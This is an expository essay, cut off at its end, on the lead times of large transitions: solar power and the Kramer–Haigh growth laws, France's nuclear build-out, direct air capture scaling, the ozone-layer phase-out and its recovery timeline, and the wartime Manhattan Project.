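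Gross and colleagues suggest that electricity technologies are slow to reach wide use because power stations last for decades, so utilities seldom replace them. Judging by their figures, slow development matters at least as much. Compared with consumer products, ways of generating electricity took twelve years longer to get from invention to first sale and four years longer to get from first sale to wide use. Solar power is the extreme case. Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell in 1954, but the first commercial plants did not connect to the German grid until 1991, after 37 years of development. Wide use in Germany followed 18 years later, in 2009.

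Efficient gas-fired power stations show that the last stage can be quick once a technology is mature. A European rule restricted the use of gas for electricity from 1975 to 1990. When it ended, British companies took five years to bring these stations into wide use, because manufacturers had been selling them abroad since 1970.

These durations leave out failed technologies, and one of the 13 that Gross and colleagues studied, the LED lamp, had not yet met the definition in Britain by 2016. When a technology is still growing, they have to use its current size as the peak, which underestimates the time it takes to reach wide use. German solar capacity has more than doubled since their study, which moves its date of wide use from 2009 to about 2011.

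### Two laws of growth

In *No Quick Switch to Low-Carbon Energy* (*Nature*, 2009), Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, who worked for the oil company Shell, proposed two "laws" to describe how energy sources grow worldwide. Under the first, a new source grows about tenfold per decade, or 26% a year, until it supplies around 1% of the world's energy. Under the second, it then adds a similar amount each year until it settles at its final share of the market.

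Kramer and Haigh doubted that money could do much to speed up the exponential stage. An industry can't build a hundred plants until it has engineers who have built ten, along with the factories and suppliers to support them. A large plant takes years to build and more years before it runs reliably, and the next plants depend on learning what went wrong with it. This growth has a high serial depth because each round has to wait for the one before.

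The straight line comes from how slowly power stations are replaced. If they last 25 to 50 years, only 2% to 4% need replacing in any year. Suppose a country will eventually have 1,000 plants of a new type, each lasting 40 years. In the long run it will need 25 new plants a year. An industry that built all 1,000 within ten years would need the capacity to build 100 a year, and would then have almost no orders for the next thirty years. Few investors would pay for factories that would stand idle for so long. A government could pay for them instead, or close old plants early, but it would have to bear the cost of either measure.

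The same reasoning applies to proposals for an effort on the scale of a world war. A country at war can redirect its factories and workers for a few years, but replacing an energy system takes decades. Such an effort is likely to lose public support before the work is finished, or to leave an industry much too large for the orders that remain.

### Testing the laws on solar power

Kramer and Haigh put solar power at 0.01% of world energy in 2009. Tenfold growth per decade would have brought it to 0.1% in 2019 and 1% in 2029.

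Solar power reached that point well ahead of time. According to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), the International Energy Agency estimates that solar panels generated about 2,800 terawatt-hours in 2025, or about 10 exajoules. That was 600 terawatt-hours more than in 2024 and over twice the output of 2022. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply at just over 600 exajoules. The shares in the last column are calculated from these figures.

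| Year | Share at tenfold growth per decade | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2022 | 0.2% | under 0.9% |
| 2024 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Solar power therefore passed 1% in 2023 or 2024, five or six years earlier than the law predicts, and by 2025 its share was four times the predicted level. The share had grown by about 38% a year instead of the predicted 26%.

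The counting method does not explain the gap. According to *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026), the Energy Institute now counts only the electricity that solar panels produce. Until 2024, it counted the fossil fuel that a power station would have burned to produce the same electricity. The older method would more than double solar power's share.

It is too early to say whether solar power has entered linear growth. Output still grew by 27% in 2025, roughly the old exponential rate. But under linear growth the amount added each year stays the same, and installations rose by only 12% in 2025, to 605 gigawatts of panels. Growth may be starting to shift from exponential to linear, at a higher share than Kramer and Haigh expected.

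One reason for the faster growth is that solar panels are small and identical. A nuclear engineer may complete two or three plants in a career, whereas a panel factory makes thousands of copies a day. A panel manufacturer can therefore try an improvement and see the result within months. Zurbriggen, Brazzola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Short-term action is key for gigaton-scale Direct Air Capture by 2050* that modular technologies have spread faster because companies learn with each round of improvement, mass production cuts costs, and lower costs bring in more orders. Kramer and Haigh's argument about serial depth still holds for solar panels, but each round takes much less time.

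The other reasons are subsidies and Chinese manufacturing. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years, which created a market long before panels could compete on cost. Chinese companies, with cheap loans and support from local governments, built very large factories to serve that market and others like it. China now makes more than 80% of the world's panels. It has also become the largest installer, with 368 of the 605 gigawatts added in 2025, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026).

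So money did speed up deployment in this case, contrary to what Kramer and Haigh expected. But the product had already been through 37 years of development before its first commercial use on a grid.

### France after 1973

France's nuclear programme is the best-known case of a country changing its electricity supply quickly by government decision. In 1973 France depended heavily on imported oil. In March 1974, a few months after the oil price quadrupled, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that nuclear reactors would in time generate all of the country's electricity. *The history and politics of energy transitions* (Sovacool, 2016) gives the targets as 80 nuclear plants by 1985 and 170 by 2000. Work began at once at Tricastin, Gravelines and Dampierre.

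France began building about 40 reactors between 1974 and 1980, almost six a year. The table covers pressurised-water reactors, the type used throughout the programme.

| End of year | Reactors connected to the grid | Nuclear share of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 4 | 10% |
| 1980 | 13 | about 24% |
| 1982 | 23 | almost 40% |
| 1985 | 37 | about 65% |
| 1990 | 51 | about 75% |
| 1999 | 58 | about 75% |

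The first reactors at the three new sites started supplying electricity in 1980, six years after the announcement. In 1982 nuclear power provided almost 40% of the country's electricity, up from 4% in 1970. That is unusually fast for such large plants, even though the programme had reached less than half of its target for 1985. Sovacool counts 56 reactors built between 1974 and 1989, but 48 were on the grid by the end of 1989, so the count is closer to the number started than to the number finished.

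France could move this fast because it had done most of the development beforehand. It set up an atomic energy commission in 1945 and started its first research reactor in 1948. In the 1950s and 1960s it built a series of gas-cooled reactors of its own design. In 1969 the government gave these up in favour of the American pressurised-water reactor, which the French company Framatome built under licence from Westinghouse. When Messmer made his announcement, France had already ordered six of the American-type reactors. Gross and colleagues count 39 years from the first wartime research in 1941 to wide use, and the crash programme covered only the last part of that period.

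The organisation of the industry also mattered. One state-owned utility, EDF, ordered, designed and operated the plants and employed its own engineers. It had reactors built in long series, starting with 34 of about 900 megawatts, so each site could reuse drawings, parts and experience from the one before. Sasol had also saved time by repeating a design. French rules stayed stable, and local opponents had few ways to stop a project.

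The reactors became more expensive as France built more of them. Arnulf Grubler, an energy researcher, estimated in *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-Up* (2010) that the real construction cost per kilowatt more than tripled between the first reactors and the last. Figures from the French national audit office, published in 2012, show that it roughly doubled. EDF had moved to larger and more complicated designs, partly to replace American technology with French, and safety requirements had become stricter. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than planners had assumed, so by the late 1980s France had more reactors than it needed, and orders almost stopped. Stock turnover would lead us to expect this drop when an industry builds a whole fleet in fifteen years, because the new reactors don't need replacing for decades.

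The pause made France's next reactor slower and more expensive to build. France started building its last reactor of the old programme in 1991 and did not start another until December 2007, at Flamanville in Normandy. EDF planned to finish it in 2012 but did not connect it to the grid until December 2024. Construction took 17 years, compared with five or six for the reactors of the 1970s, and EDF's cost estimate rose from €3.3 billion to more than €13 billion. The design was new and much more complex, and EDF began building before it had worked out all the details. Many experienced engineers and welders had retired, and faulty welds alone caused years of delay. France still had money and political support for nuclear power in 2007, but it no longer had a proven design or an industry with recent experience of building reactors.

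### The dispute over speed

France is one of ten cases that Benjamin Sovacool, a professor of energy policy, used in 2016 to argue that energy transitions are not always slow. The technologies took between 1 and 16 years to grow from 1% to 25% of their markets, and the cases together affected almost a billion people. In Indonesia, the government gave away gas stoves to replace kerosene ones, and the number in use rose from 3 million to 43 million in three years. Natural gas grew from 5% of Dutch energy supply in 1965 to 50% in 1971, after the discovery of a giant gas field at Groningen. Sovacool added that countries should now be able to carry out transitions faster because they understand them better than they used to.

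In *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, Grubler, Wilson and Nemet argued that Sovacool had compared unlike things. One of their objections was that he timed transitions up to a share of 25%, whereas historians of energy usually use 50%. They claimed that the lower threshold had halved his durations, which is an exaggeration. On the logistic curve, the S-shaped curve they use themselves, the time needed to reach a share *p* depends on ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so growing from 1% to 50% takes only about 1.3 times as long as growing from 1% to 25%. Correcting for this lengthens Sovacool's slowest case from 16 years to 21. They also compared his national cases with historical transitions that took 47 to 69 years, and most of the gap between the two remains after the correction.

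Their point about stocks and flows is stronger. Sovacool's fastest case is Brazil, where cars that can run on either petrol or ethanol reached 90% of new sales within about five years. But new sales are a flow, and fuel use depends on the stock of cars on the road. In 2010 only 40% of Brazil's registered cars were of this kind, and ethanol provided 18% of the energy used in road transport. Similarly, American regulators got catalytic converters into every new car within a year, but the devices took 10 years to reach 80% of the fleet and 20 years to reach 98%.

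Grubler and colleagues also pointed out that most of the ten countries adopted technologies that others had already developed. Their transition times therefore exclude the formative phase, and they could buy cheaper and better equipment than the pioneers had. Many of the markets were small, and the new device usually fitted into an existing system. Transitions take much longer when more has to change. American railways took 12 years to replace most of their steam locomotives, 26 years to upgrade their track, and 54 years to build the network. The Soviet Union took about as long for each, despite central planning.

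Sovacool accepts part of this, concluding that both sides are right and that the answer often depends on when one starts counting. One could date the French programme from the Messmer Plan in 1974 or from the atomic energy commission in 1945. His figure of 11 years for France fits neither date well. Nuclear power already had 4% of the electricity market in 1970 and reached 25% only around 1980, so growth from 1% to 25% probably took longer than 11 years.

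The two positions are compatible on lead time. Sovacool's cases show that deployment can take ten years or less when a mature technology replaces an older one and the government pushes hard. They do not show that a country can develop a technology that quickly, or that the whole world can change its energy system as fast as the Netherlands did.

Even deployment takes more than money and planning if a powerful industry resists. Roberts, Geels and colleagues (2018) observe in *The Politics of Accelerating Low-Carbon Transitions* that many fast transitions took place where the old industry was weak or the government bought off its opposition. Dutch coal mining was already in trouble when gas arrived, and the government gave the state mining company a share in the gas field and retrained the miners. Denmark, which switched quickly to district heating after 1973, had no strong oil industry of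 its own to oppose the change, and France had little coal, oil or gas left to defend.

### Emergency carbon removal

Direct air capture is a newer technology, still in its formative phase or perhaps not yet there. A plant draws in ordinary air, removes the carbon dioxide with a chemical, and sends it to be stored underground. The technology could in principle undo past emissions, so some researchers have asked what a government could achieve by treating it as a wartime project.

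Hanna, Abdulla and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency deployment of direct air capture*, modelled such a crash programme. In one version the United States spends 5% of its national income on it, and in two others groups of countries share the cost. Initial spending is between $1 trillion and $1.6 trillion a year. The researchers assumed that industry can build five plants in 2025, each capturing a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and that the number built can rise by at most 20% a year. They chose this limit from mixed evidence. Solar power grew by an average of 46% a year between 2007 and 2018, while French nuclear power grew by 12% to 41% in most years from 1977 to 1987 and by less than 10% afterwards.

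With these assumptions, most of the money goes unspent for decades. The number of plants in 2050 is about

5 × (1.2²⁶ − 1) / 0.2 ≈ 2,800

These remove about 2.2 billion tonnes a year after subtracting the emissions from running them, or roughly 6% of the carbon dioxide the world emitted from fossil fuels in 2025. The budget does not become the limit until some time between 2050 and 2060, after which growth is linear, much as Kramer and Haigh would predict. By 2075 the programme removes 13 to 20 billion tonnes a year. If other climate policy follows current trends, the world still warms by 2.4 to 2.5 °C by 2100.

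The result depends heavily on both the growth limit and the starting date. At 25% a year instead of 20%, removal in 2050 would be about 5 billion tonnes. If the same programme began five years later, the formula gives about 1,100 plants in 2050 instead of 2,800, and no later increase in budget could make up the difference by then. Hanna and colleagues therefore recommend building some plants early, even at high cost and before any emergency, because a larger industry can expand by more each year.

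The world has not done this. Zurbriggen and colleagues estimate that about 27 small plants captured a total of 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. In their own model, capacity starts in 2030 at the level companies have planned, about 9 million tonnes a year, and then grows at the historical rate of one of three other technologies. The last column of the table shows the case in which governments multiply the 2030 capacity by ten and also guarantee future demand.

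| Capture grows like | Median capture in 2050, current plans (million tonnes a year) | Median with strong policy (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Liquefied natural gas (about 4% a year) | 20 | 180 |
| Ammonia production (about 11%) | 70 | 600 |
| Wind power (about 20%) | 250 | 1,600 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from building early. If the technology grows as ammonia production did, the tenfold start alone raises the 2050 figure to about 500 million tonnes, while each measure to secure future demand adds 5% or less. By 2100 the early start matters much less if the technology grows fast, because growth slows as demand is met and a later start catches up.

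This is a weaker argument for an early push than it appears. Zurbriggen and colleagues assume that the growth rate stays the same after the push, and in a model of exponential growth, a start ten times as large then leads almost automatically to a much larger result. The synthetic-fuel plants and giant wind turbines of the 1980s added early capacity but led to no further growth, because the designs weren't ready or the market disappeared. An early push is more likely to work if it pays for many small plants of different designs than if it commits to one design on a large scale.

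In *The Uncertain Policy Price of Scaling Direct Air Capture*, Chiani, Andreoni and colleagues (2026) examined how far money can help expand the technology. They ran an economic model of the energy system 3,000 times for each of two levels of climate ambition, varying costs, growth rates, interest rates and subsidies. Direct air capture reached a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050 in only 4% of the runs with current national pledges and 6% of those with stricter long-term targets. These percentages depend on the input ranges they chose, so they are not ordinary forecasts.

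No run reached a billion tonnes unless the subsidy peaked at $425 or more per tonne, well above the $180 offered by the American tax credit. With strict climate targets, raising the peak further made little difference, because the maximum growth rate was then the limit. The cost and energy use of the plants mattered much less than growth and subsidies. Reaching a billion tonnes took total subsidies of about $900 billion with strict targets and $3 trillion without them.

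Hydrogen made with low-carbon electricity faces a similar problem. Adrian Odenweller and Falko Ueckerdt tracked 190 projects for *The Green Hydrogen Ambition and Implementation Gap* (2025) and found that companies finished on schedule only 7% of the capacity they had announced for 2023. If air-capture companies did no better, the 9 million tonnes planned for 2030 would shrink to about 600,000, and even a tenfold increase on that would only bring the industry roughly back to its current plans.

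## Protecting the ozone layer

Governments and chemical companies replaced ozone-damaging gases much faster than the world has replaced any of its main energy sources. But the ozone layer over Antarctica will not recover until the second half of this century, because the gases already in the air take decades to break down. The ozone layer, which lies in the stratosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops.

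### From hypothesis to treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers used from the 1930s in refrigerators, and later in spray cans, foams and solvents. They were popular because they don't burn and react with almost nothing. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that this stability made them dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift upwards until strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

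Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs stay in the air for 40 to 150 years.

Governments began restricting CFCs before anyone had observed a loss of ozone. They started with spray cans, which were the largest use and the easiest to give up. The United States banned most CFC spray cans from late 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Manufacturers switched to hydrocarbon propellants, which were cheaper, or to pumps and roll-on sticks. World production of the two main CFCs fell by about a quarter between 1974 and 1982. But CFC use in refrigeration, foams and solvents kept growing, and by 1987 production was back to roughly its 1974 level.

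In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their Halley station was thinning sharply every spring. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units would form a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* gives the lowest value over Antarctica as 194 units in 1979, 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", because the models left out reactions on the icy clouds that form in the polar winter.

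Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about whether chlorine or unusual winds had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Research aircraft were collecting the decisive measurements there in the same weeks. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the late 1990s. Its members agreed to a complete phase-out in London in 1990 and moved the date forward in Copenhagen in 1992. Developing countries got at least ten more years for most substances.

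| Substance | Main uses | End of production, industrial countries | End of production, developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halons | Fire extinguishers | 1994 | 2010 |
| CFCs | Cooling, foams, sprays, solvents | 1996 | 2010 |
| Methyl chloroform | Solvent | 1996 | 2015 |
| Methyl bromide | Fumigating soil | 2005 | 2015 |
| HCFCs (weaker relatives of CFCs) | Interim substitutes | 2020 | 2030 |

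The dates allow some exemptions, such as small amounts of HCFCs for servicing old equipment.

The lead time starts with the decision to act, so it excludes the 13 years between the hypothesis and the treaty. Counting from the treaty in 1987, deployment took 9 years in industrial countries and 23 in developing ones. Development mostly came before deployment or overlapped with it. The response lag, from when the gases peaked around 2000 to when the ozone layer recovers over Antarctica, will be at least 65 years.

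### Substitutes that were almost ready

Before the treaty, the American industry's lobby accepted a limit on the growth of CFCs but opposed deep near-term cuts, arguing that there were no good substitutes. Industrial countries stopped producing CFCs about two years before the original deadline for halving them.

This was partly because companies had already done much of the development. DuPont, the largest producer, started looking for substitutes soon after the 1974 paper and spent about $15 million on the search. It stopped around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely and the candidates cost several times as much as CFCs. By then its chemists knew which compounds were promising, including HFC-134a, a chlorine-free refrigerant first made in the 1930s. DuPont resumed the work in 1986 and said substitutes could be on sale in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The British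 company ICI opened a commercial HFC-134a plant in 1990.

The producers saved time by fast-tracking. Testing a new refrigerant for long-term toxicity means exposing animals to it for about two years and then examining them, and extra money does not speed this up. More than a dozen producers shared the cost of the tests and built their first factories while the tests were still running. If HFC-134a had turned out to cause cancer, they would have lost the factories.

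The users of CFCs surprised people more than the producers did. Electronics companies had regarded CFC-113 as essential for cleaning circuit boards, and American military specifications in effect required it. In January 1988, four months after the treaty, AT&T and a small company, Petroferm, presented a cleaner made from citrus oils that could do much of the same work. Northern Telecom, a Canadian manufacturer, changed its soldering process so that the boards no longer needed cleaning. It stopped using CFC-113 within about three years and saved more money than it spent. These companies had not looked hard for alternatives earlier because CFCs were cheap and no restrictions were imminent.

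Edward Parson's history of the negotiations, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit for the phase-out of CFCs to the expert panels that the treaty set up. Engineers from the companies that used CFCs reviewed each use and reported what was feasible. Their reports made tighter limits possible, which in turn gave companies a reason to look for further reductions. The United States also taxed CFCs from 1990, which more than doubled their price.

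Existing equipment slowed the move away from CFCs, as the slow replacement of equipment does in energy. In 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked DuPont to keep making CFCs until the end of 1995, a year longer than it had planned, because millions of car air conditioners still needed refills. The fast switch to HFCs also created a climate problem. HFCs spare the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to phase them down as well.

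According to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Industrial countries pay developing countries' extra costs through a common fund. In November 2026 they agreed to contribute $695 million for 2027 to 2029, or about $230 million a year, which is tiny compared with the cost of any energy transition.

### Why recovery takes decades

CFCs break down only where ultraviolet light is strong enough, high in the stratosphere, and in any one year only a small part of the atmosphere passes through that region. Each gas therefore disappears at a roughly constant rate. If emissions stop completely, the fraction left after *t* years is

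e^(−*t*/*τ*)

where *τ* is the atmospheric lifetime of the gas.

| Gas | Lifetime (years) | Left after 10 years | Left after 30 years | Left after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl chloroform | 5 | 14% | 0.2% | almost none |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 30 | 72% | 37% | 19% |
| CFC-11 | 52 | 83% | 56% | 38% |
| CFC-12 | 102 | 91% | 75% | 61% |

Much of the early progress came from the decline of methyl chloroform, which had nearly vanished within two decades of the ban. CFC-11 and CFC-12 contain more than half of the man-made chlorine still in the air, so a calculation with these two shows roughly how long recovery must take.

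In 2000 the air contained about 260 parts per trillion of CFC-11, which has three chlorine atoms per molecule, and 540 of CFC-12, which has two. That makes 780 + 1,080 = 1,860 parts per trillion of chlorine. In 1980, the usual benchmark for recovery, the figure was about 1,095. If every emission had stopped in 2000, the time needed to get back to the 1980 level would be the solution of

780 e^(−*t*/52) + 1,080 e^(−*t*/102) = 1,095

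which is about 40 years. Even a perfect and immediate clean-up could not have restored the 1980 level before 2040, and the stratosphere lags a few years behind the air near the ground.

Emissions continued after 2000. Old refrigerators and insulating foam kept leaking, developing countries were still producing CFCs legally until 2010, and some factories in eastern China made CFC-11 illegally after that. By 2026, CFC-11 and CFC-12 had fallen only to about 210 and 480 parts per trillion. Starting the same calculation from these levels gives 28 years, or 2054. The emissions since 2000 have therefore delayed this date by about 14 years, and some of that delay was avoidable, for example by collecting the gas from old equipment. Money spent now can still prevent further emissions, but it cannot make the gas already in the air decay faster. Filtering it out is not realistic either, because only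 about one molecule of air in two billion is CFC-12. Carbon dioxide is almost a million times more common and is already difficult to collect in direct air capture plants.

The official projections are later than 2054 because they include continuing emissions and other gases. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment every four years. The executive summary of the newest edition is on NOAA's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and the full report is due at the end of 2026. The last complete edition, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In November 2026 NASA gave a later date for the Antarctic, the 2070s. A simple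 extrapolation agrees with this date. Since 2000, ozone-depleting gases over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole, so at the same pace the full return would take about 75 years from 2000.

A treaty exemption may add more delay. It lets factories use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators believed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes, according to the summary in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, these emissions would delay recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years, to about 2073. That date appears to refer to the level of the harmful gases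 and not to ozone itself, so it may not conflict with the 2040 date. Ozone can recover sooner because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. Governments can still stop the emissions from factories, whereas they can only wait for old CFCs to decay.

Slow recovery is also hard to see from one year to the next. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because the winds that circle Antarctica were unusually strong. NASA scientist Paul Newman, quoted by NOAA (2026), estimates that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles (about 10% to 20%) larger if ozone-depleting gases had still been at their 2000 level.

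### What a later start would have cost

Paul Newman, Luke Oman and colleagues modelled a world without the treaty in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009). Their computer model combined the chemistry of the stratosphere with its winds and temperatures, and they assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3% a year. In the model, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The polar ozone holes lasted all year. In the 2050s, ozone also collapsed in the lower stratosphere over the tropics, where ozone loss had cooled the air enough for the same cloud chemistry as in Antarctica. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers.

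Governments seem unlikely to have let production grow for decades while this happened, so the model estimates the damage from never acting rather than from acting late. A comparison over a shorter period is more realistic. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated in 2015 that without the treaty the Antarctic ozone hole would already have been about 40% larger by 2013.

The decay calculation gives a rough estimate of how much a later phase-out would have delayed recovery. In the late 1980s the air was gaining about 10 parts per trillion of CFC-11 and 18 of CFC-12 each year. If the same phase-out had begun ten years later, and these gains had continued for the extra decade, the two gases would have reached about 360 and 720 parts per trillion in 2010, together containing 2,520 parts per trillion of chlorine. Even with no emissions afterwards, the chlorine would have taken about 63 years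 to fall back to 1,095, reaching that level in 2073 instead of 2040.

A ten-year delay therefore postpones recovery by about 33 years, because the gas accumulates during the delay and lengthens the response lag. The start-by subtraction treats that lag as fixed, so it would give a postponement of only ten years.

An early start also shortened the wait for the most important benefit, preventing the worst harm. The gases stopped increasing over Antarctica around 2000, only 13 years after the treaty, which was soon enough to avoid the outcome in Newman's model. The lead time was therefore a little over a decade if "major effect" means preventing that harm, but about 80 years if it means restoring the layer.

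### Why other risks may be harder

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could expect to sell the more expensive substitutes to the same customers. After DuPont committed to a phase-out in March 1988, it had good reason to want its competitors bound by the same rules. Oil and coal companies are far more numerous, depend on the products that harm the climate, and mostly would not sell the replacements.

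The availability of substitutes probably mattered even more, because the same treaty worked much more slowly where none existed. Exemptions allowed CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after 1996, while drug companies reformulated the medicines and ran new clinical trials. Industrial countries stopped making halon 1301 more than 30 years ago. Aircraft still carry it to put out fires because nothing else works well enough, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Airlines depend on recycled stocks, and negotiators were still discussing the problem in July 2026.

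## The atomic bomb and synthetic rubber in the Second World War

Governments could phase out CFCs quickly because companies had already done much of the work on substitutes. Of two American crash programmes in the Second World War, only the synthetic rubber programme had a similar head start. German and Russian chemists had already developed the product, so the programme mainly had to build factories. The Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, also had to solve new scientific problems. The bomb cost about $2 billion, and the country spent as much on rubber, according to NIST, the American standards agency. The B-29 bomber cost even more, about $3 billion, according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*.

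### From the discovery of fission to Hiroshima

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover nuclear fission in Berlin |
| October 1939 | President Roosevelt sets up a small committee on uranium |
| March 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculate that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb |
| October 1941 | Roosevelt approves a much larger research effort |
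| August 1942 | The US Army creates the Manhattan District to build the plants |
| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago starts the first nuclear chain reaction |
| July 1945 | Scientists test a bomb in New Mexico |
| August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

The path took six years and eight months, and the crash programme took up the last three. At its peak in 1944, the programme employed about 125,000 people. Turnover was so high that more than half a million worked on it at some point.

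The committee of 1939 achieved little. Its first research grant was $6,000, and many physicists thought that a bomb would need tonnes of uranium. Frisch and Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, realised that a bomb could use uranium-235 alone, an isotope that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. They estimated that this would take 1 to 10 kilograms. The estimate was too low, but it was close enough to change the question from whether a bomb was possible to how to separate the isotope.

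In the summer of 1941 a British committee reported that an atomic bomb was feasible and sent its findings to Washington, where the chairman of the American committee left them in his safe. Mark Oliphant, another Birmingham physicist, flew over in August to find out why nobody had replied, and persuaded leading American scientists to press for action. Two people had made the decisive calculation without a laboratory, so lack of money doesn't explain the slow start. American officials could probably have acted on the calculation a year earlier.

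### Several routes to the same material

A bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to ordinary uranium and only about 1% lighter, which makes it very hard to separate. Plutonium has to be made in a nuclear reactor. In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders compared five methods, three for separating uranium and two for making plutonium in different types of reactor. None had produced more than tiny samples. James Conant, the chemist who led the review, warned that if they dropped some methods, they might be left with a slower one. The leaders recommended pursuing all five.

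A simple calculation shows what parallel routes can gain. Suppose each route is equally likely to take 6 years or 10, so that one route takes 8 years on average. If planners start *n* independent routes and need only one to work, the average wait is

6 + 4/2ⁿ years

This gives 7 years for two routes, 6.5 for three and about 6.1 for five. The effect is the reverse of the scheduling problem in which a step has to wait for the slower of two jobs, because here the project can use whichever route finishes first. Each extra route saves half as much time as the one before but may cost just as much, so a fifth makes sense only if delay is extremely harmful. The routes must also fail for different reasons, since five ways of making bomb material would have been useless if the bomb could not work.

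| Method | Wartime cost ($ million) | Result by August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (forcing uranium gas through fine filters) | 512 | Partly enriched uranium from early 1945 |
| Electromagnetic separation (bending beams of uranium in magnets) | 478 | Final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Reactors with graphite, at Hanford | 390 | Plutonium for the test and the Nagasaki bomb |
| Heavy-water plants, for the other type of reactor | 27 | A reserve that the project hardly used |
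| Thermal diffusion (separating hot and cold liquid) | 16 | Slightly enriched uranium from late 1944 |
| Centrifuges | small | Dropped in late 1942 |

No single method of enriching uranium could supply a bomb quickly enough, so in 1945 engineers used thermal diffusion for the first slight enrichment, gaseous diffusion for the next stage and electromagnetic separation for the last. The formula leaves out the benefit of combining methods, because it assigns no value to a method until that method succeeds completely.

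The Navy had separately developed thermal diffusion, which had not been among the five methods, and the Army took it up only in the summer of 1944. A contractor then built the plant in about three months, and it brought the Hiroshima bomb forward by roughly a week. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later wished he had started it sooner and made it larger.

The project also saved time by starting to build plants before their technology was proven. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, work on the plutonium complex at Hanford, in Washington State, began only six months after ground was broken for a pilot plant in Tennessee. The pilot reactor did not run until November 1943, when Hanford was already well under way. Groves likewise started the gaseous diffusion plant before anyone had a working filter. In January 1944 he switched to a different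 filter, and workers had to strip and re-equip a factory built for the old one.

Generous margins helped too. Physicists thought that the first Hanford reactor needed about 1,500 fuel channels, but engineers from DuPont, the company that built it, insisted on 2,004. Soon after starting up in September 1944, the reactor shut down because xenon, one of its waste products, was absorbing too many neutrons. Adding fuel in the spare channels solved the problem. Without them, DuPont would have had to rebuild the reactor.

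The heavy-water plants were cheap insurance against a failure of graphite, at 1.4% of total spending, even if they look wasteful. The electromagnetic plant cost more, and the government shut down most of it by the end of 1946, less than three years after it began producing, because gaseous diffusion was so much cheaper.

### What money could not hurry

The worst setback came from a fact that nobody could have learned until a reactor had made plutonium. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, had spent a year on a plutonium "gun" that would fire one piece of the metal into another. Measurements of the pilot reactor's first plutonium, supplied in the spring of 1944, showed that it contained an isotope that splits spontaneously, which would set off the bomb too early and ruin the explosion. Earlier samples, made in particle accelerators, had hardly any of this isotope.

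Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun in July 1944 and concentrated on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Testing the new design took another year. The scientists could not know which bomb to build until they had realistic plutonium samples, and they could not get those without a reactor. Hiring more designers in 1943 would not have changed the order of these steps. But a small group was already studying implosion, so the laboratory had an alternative to fall back on.

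Making plutonium had its own fixed delays, because uranium had to spend weeks in the reactor and then stand under water until its most intense radioactivity had faded. Only about 4% of the project's spending went to Los Alamos, while more than 90% went to factories and bomb materials. Even the more scientific of the two crash programmes was mostly a construction project, but how soon it could finish depended on a few laboratory findings.

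### The rubber stockpile as a deadline

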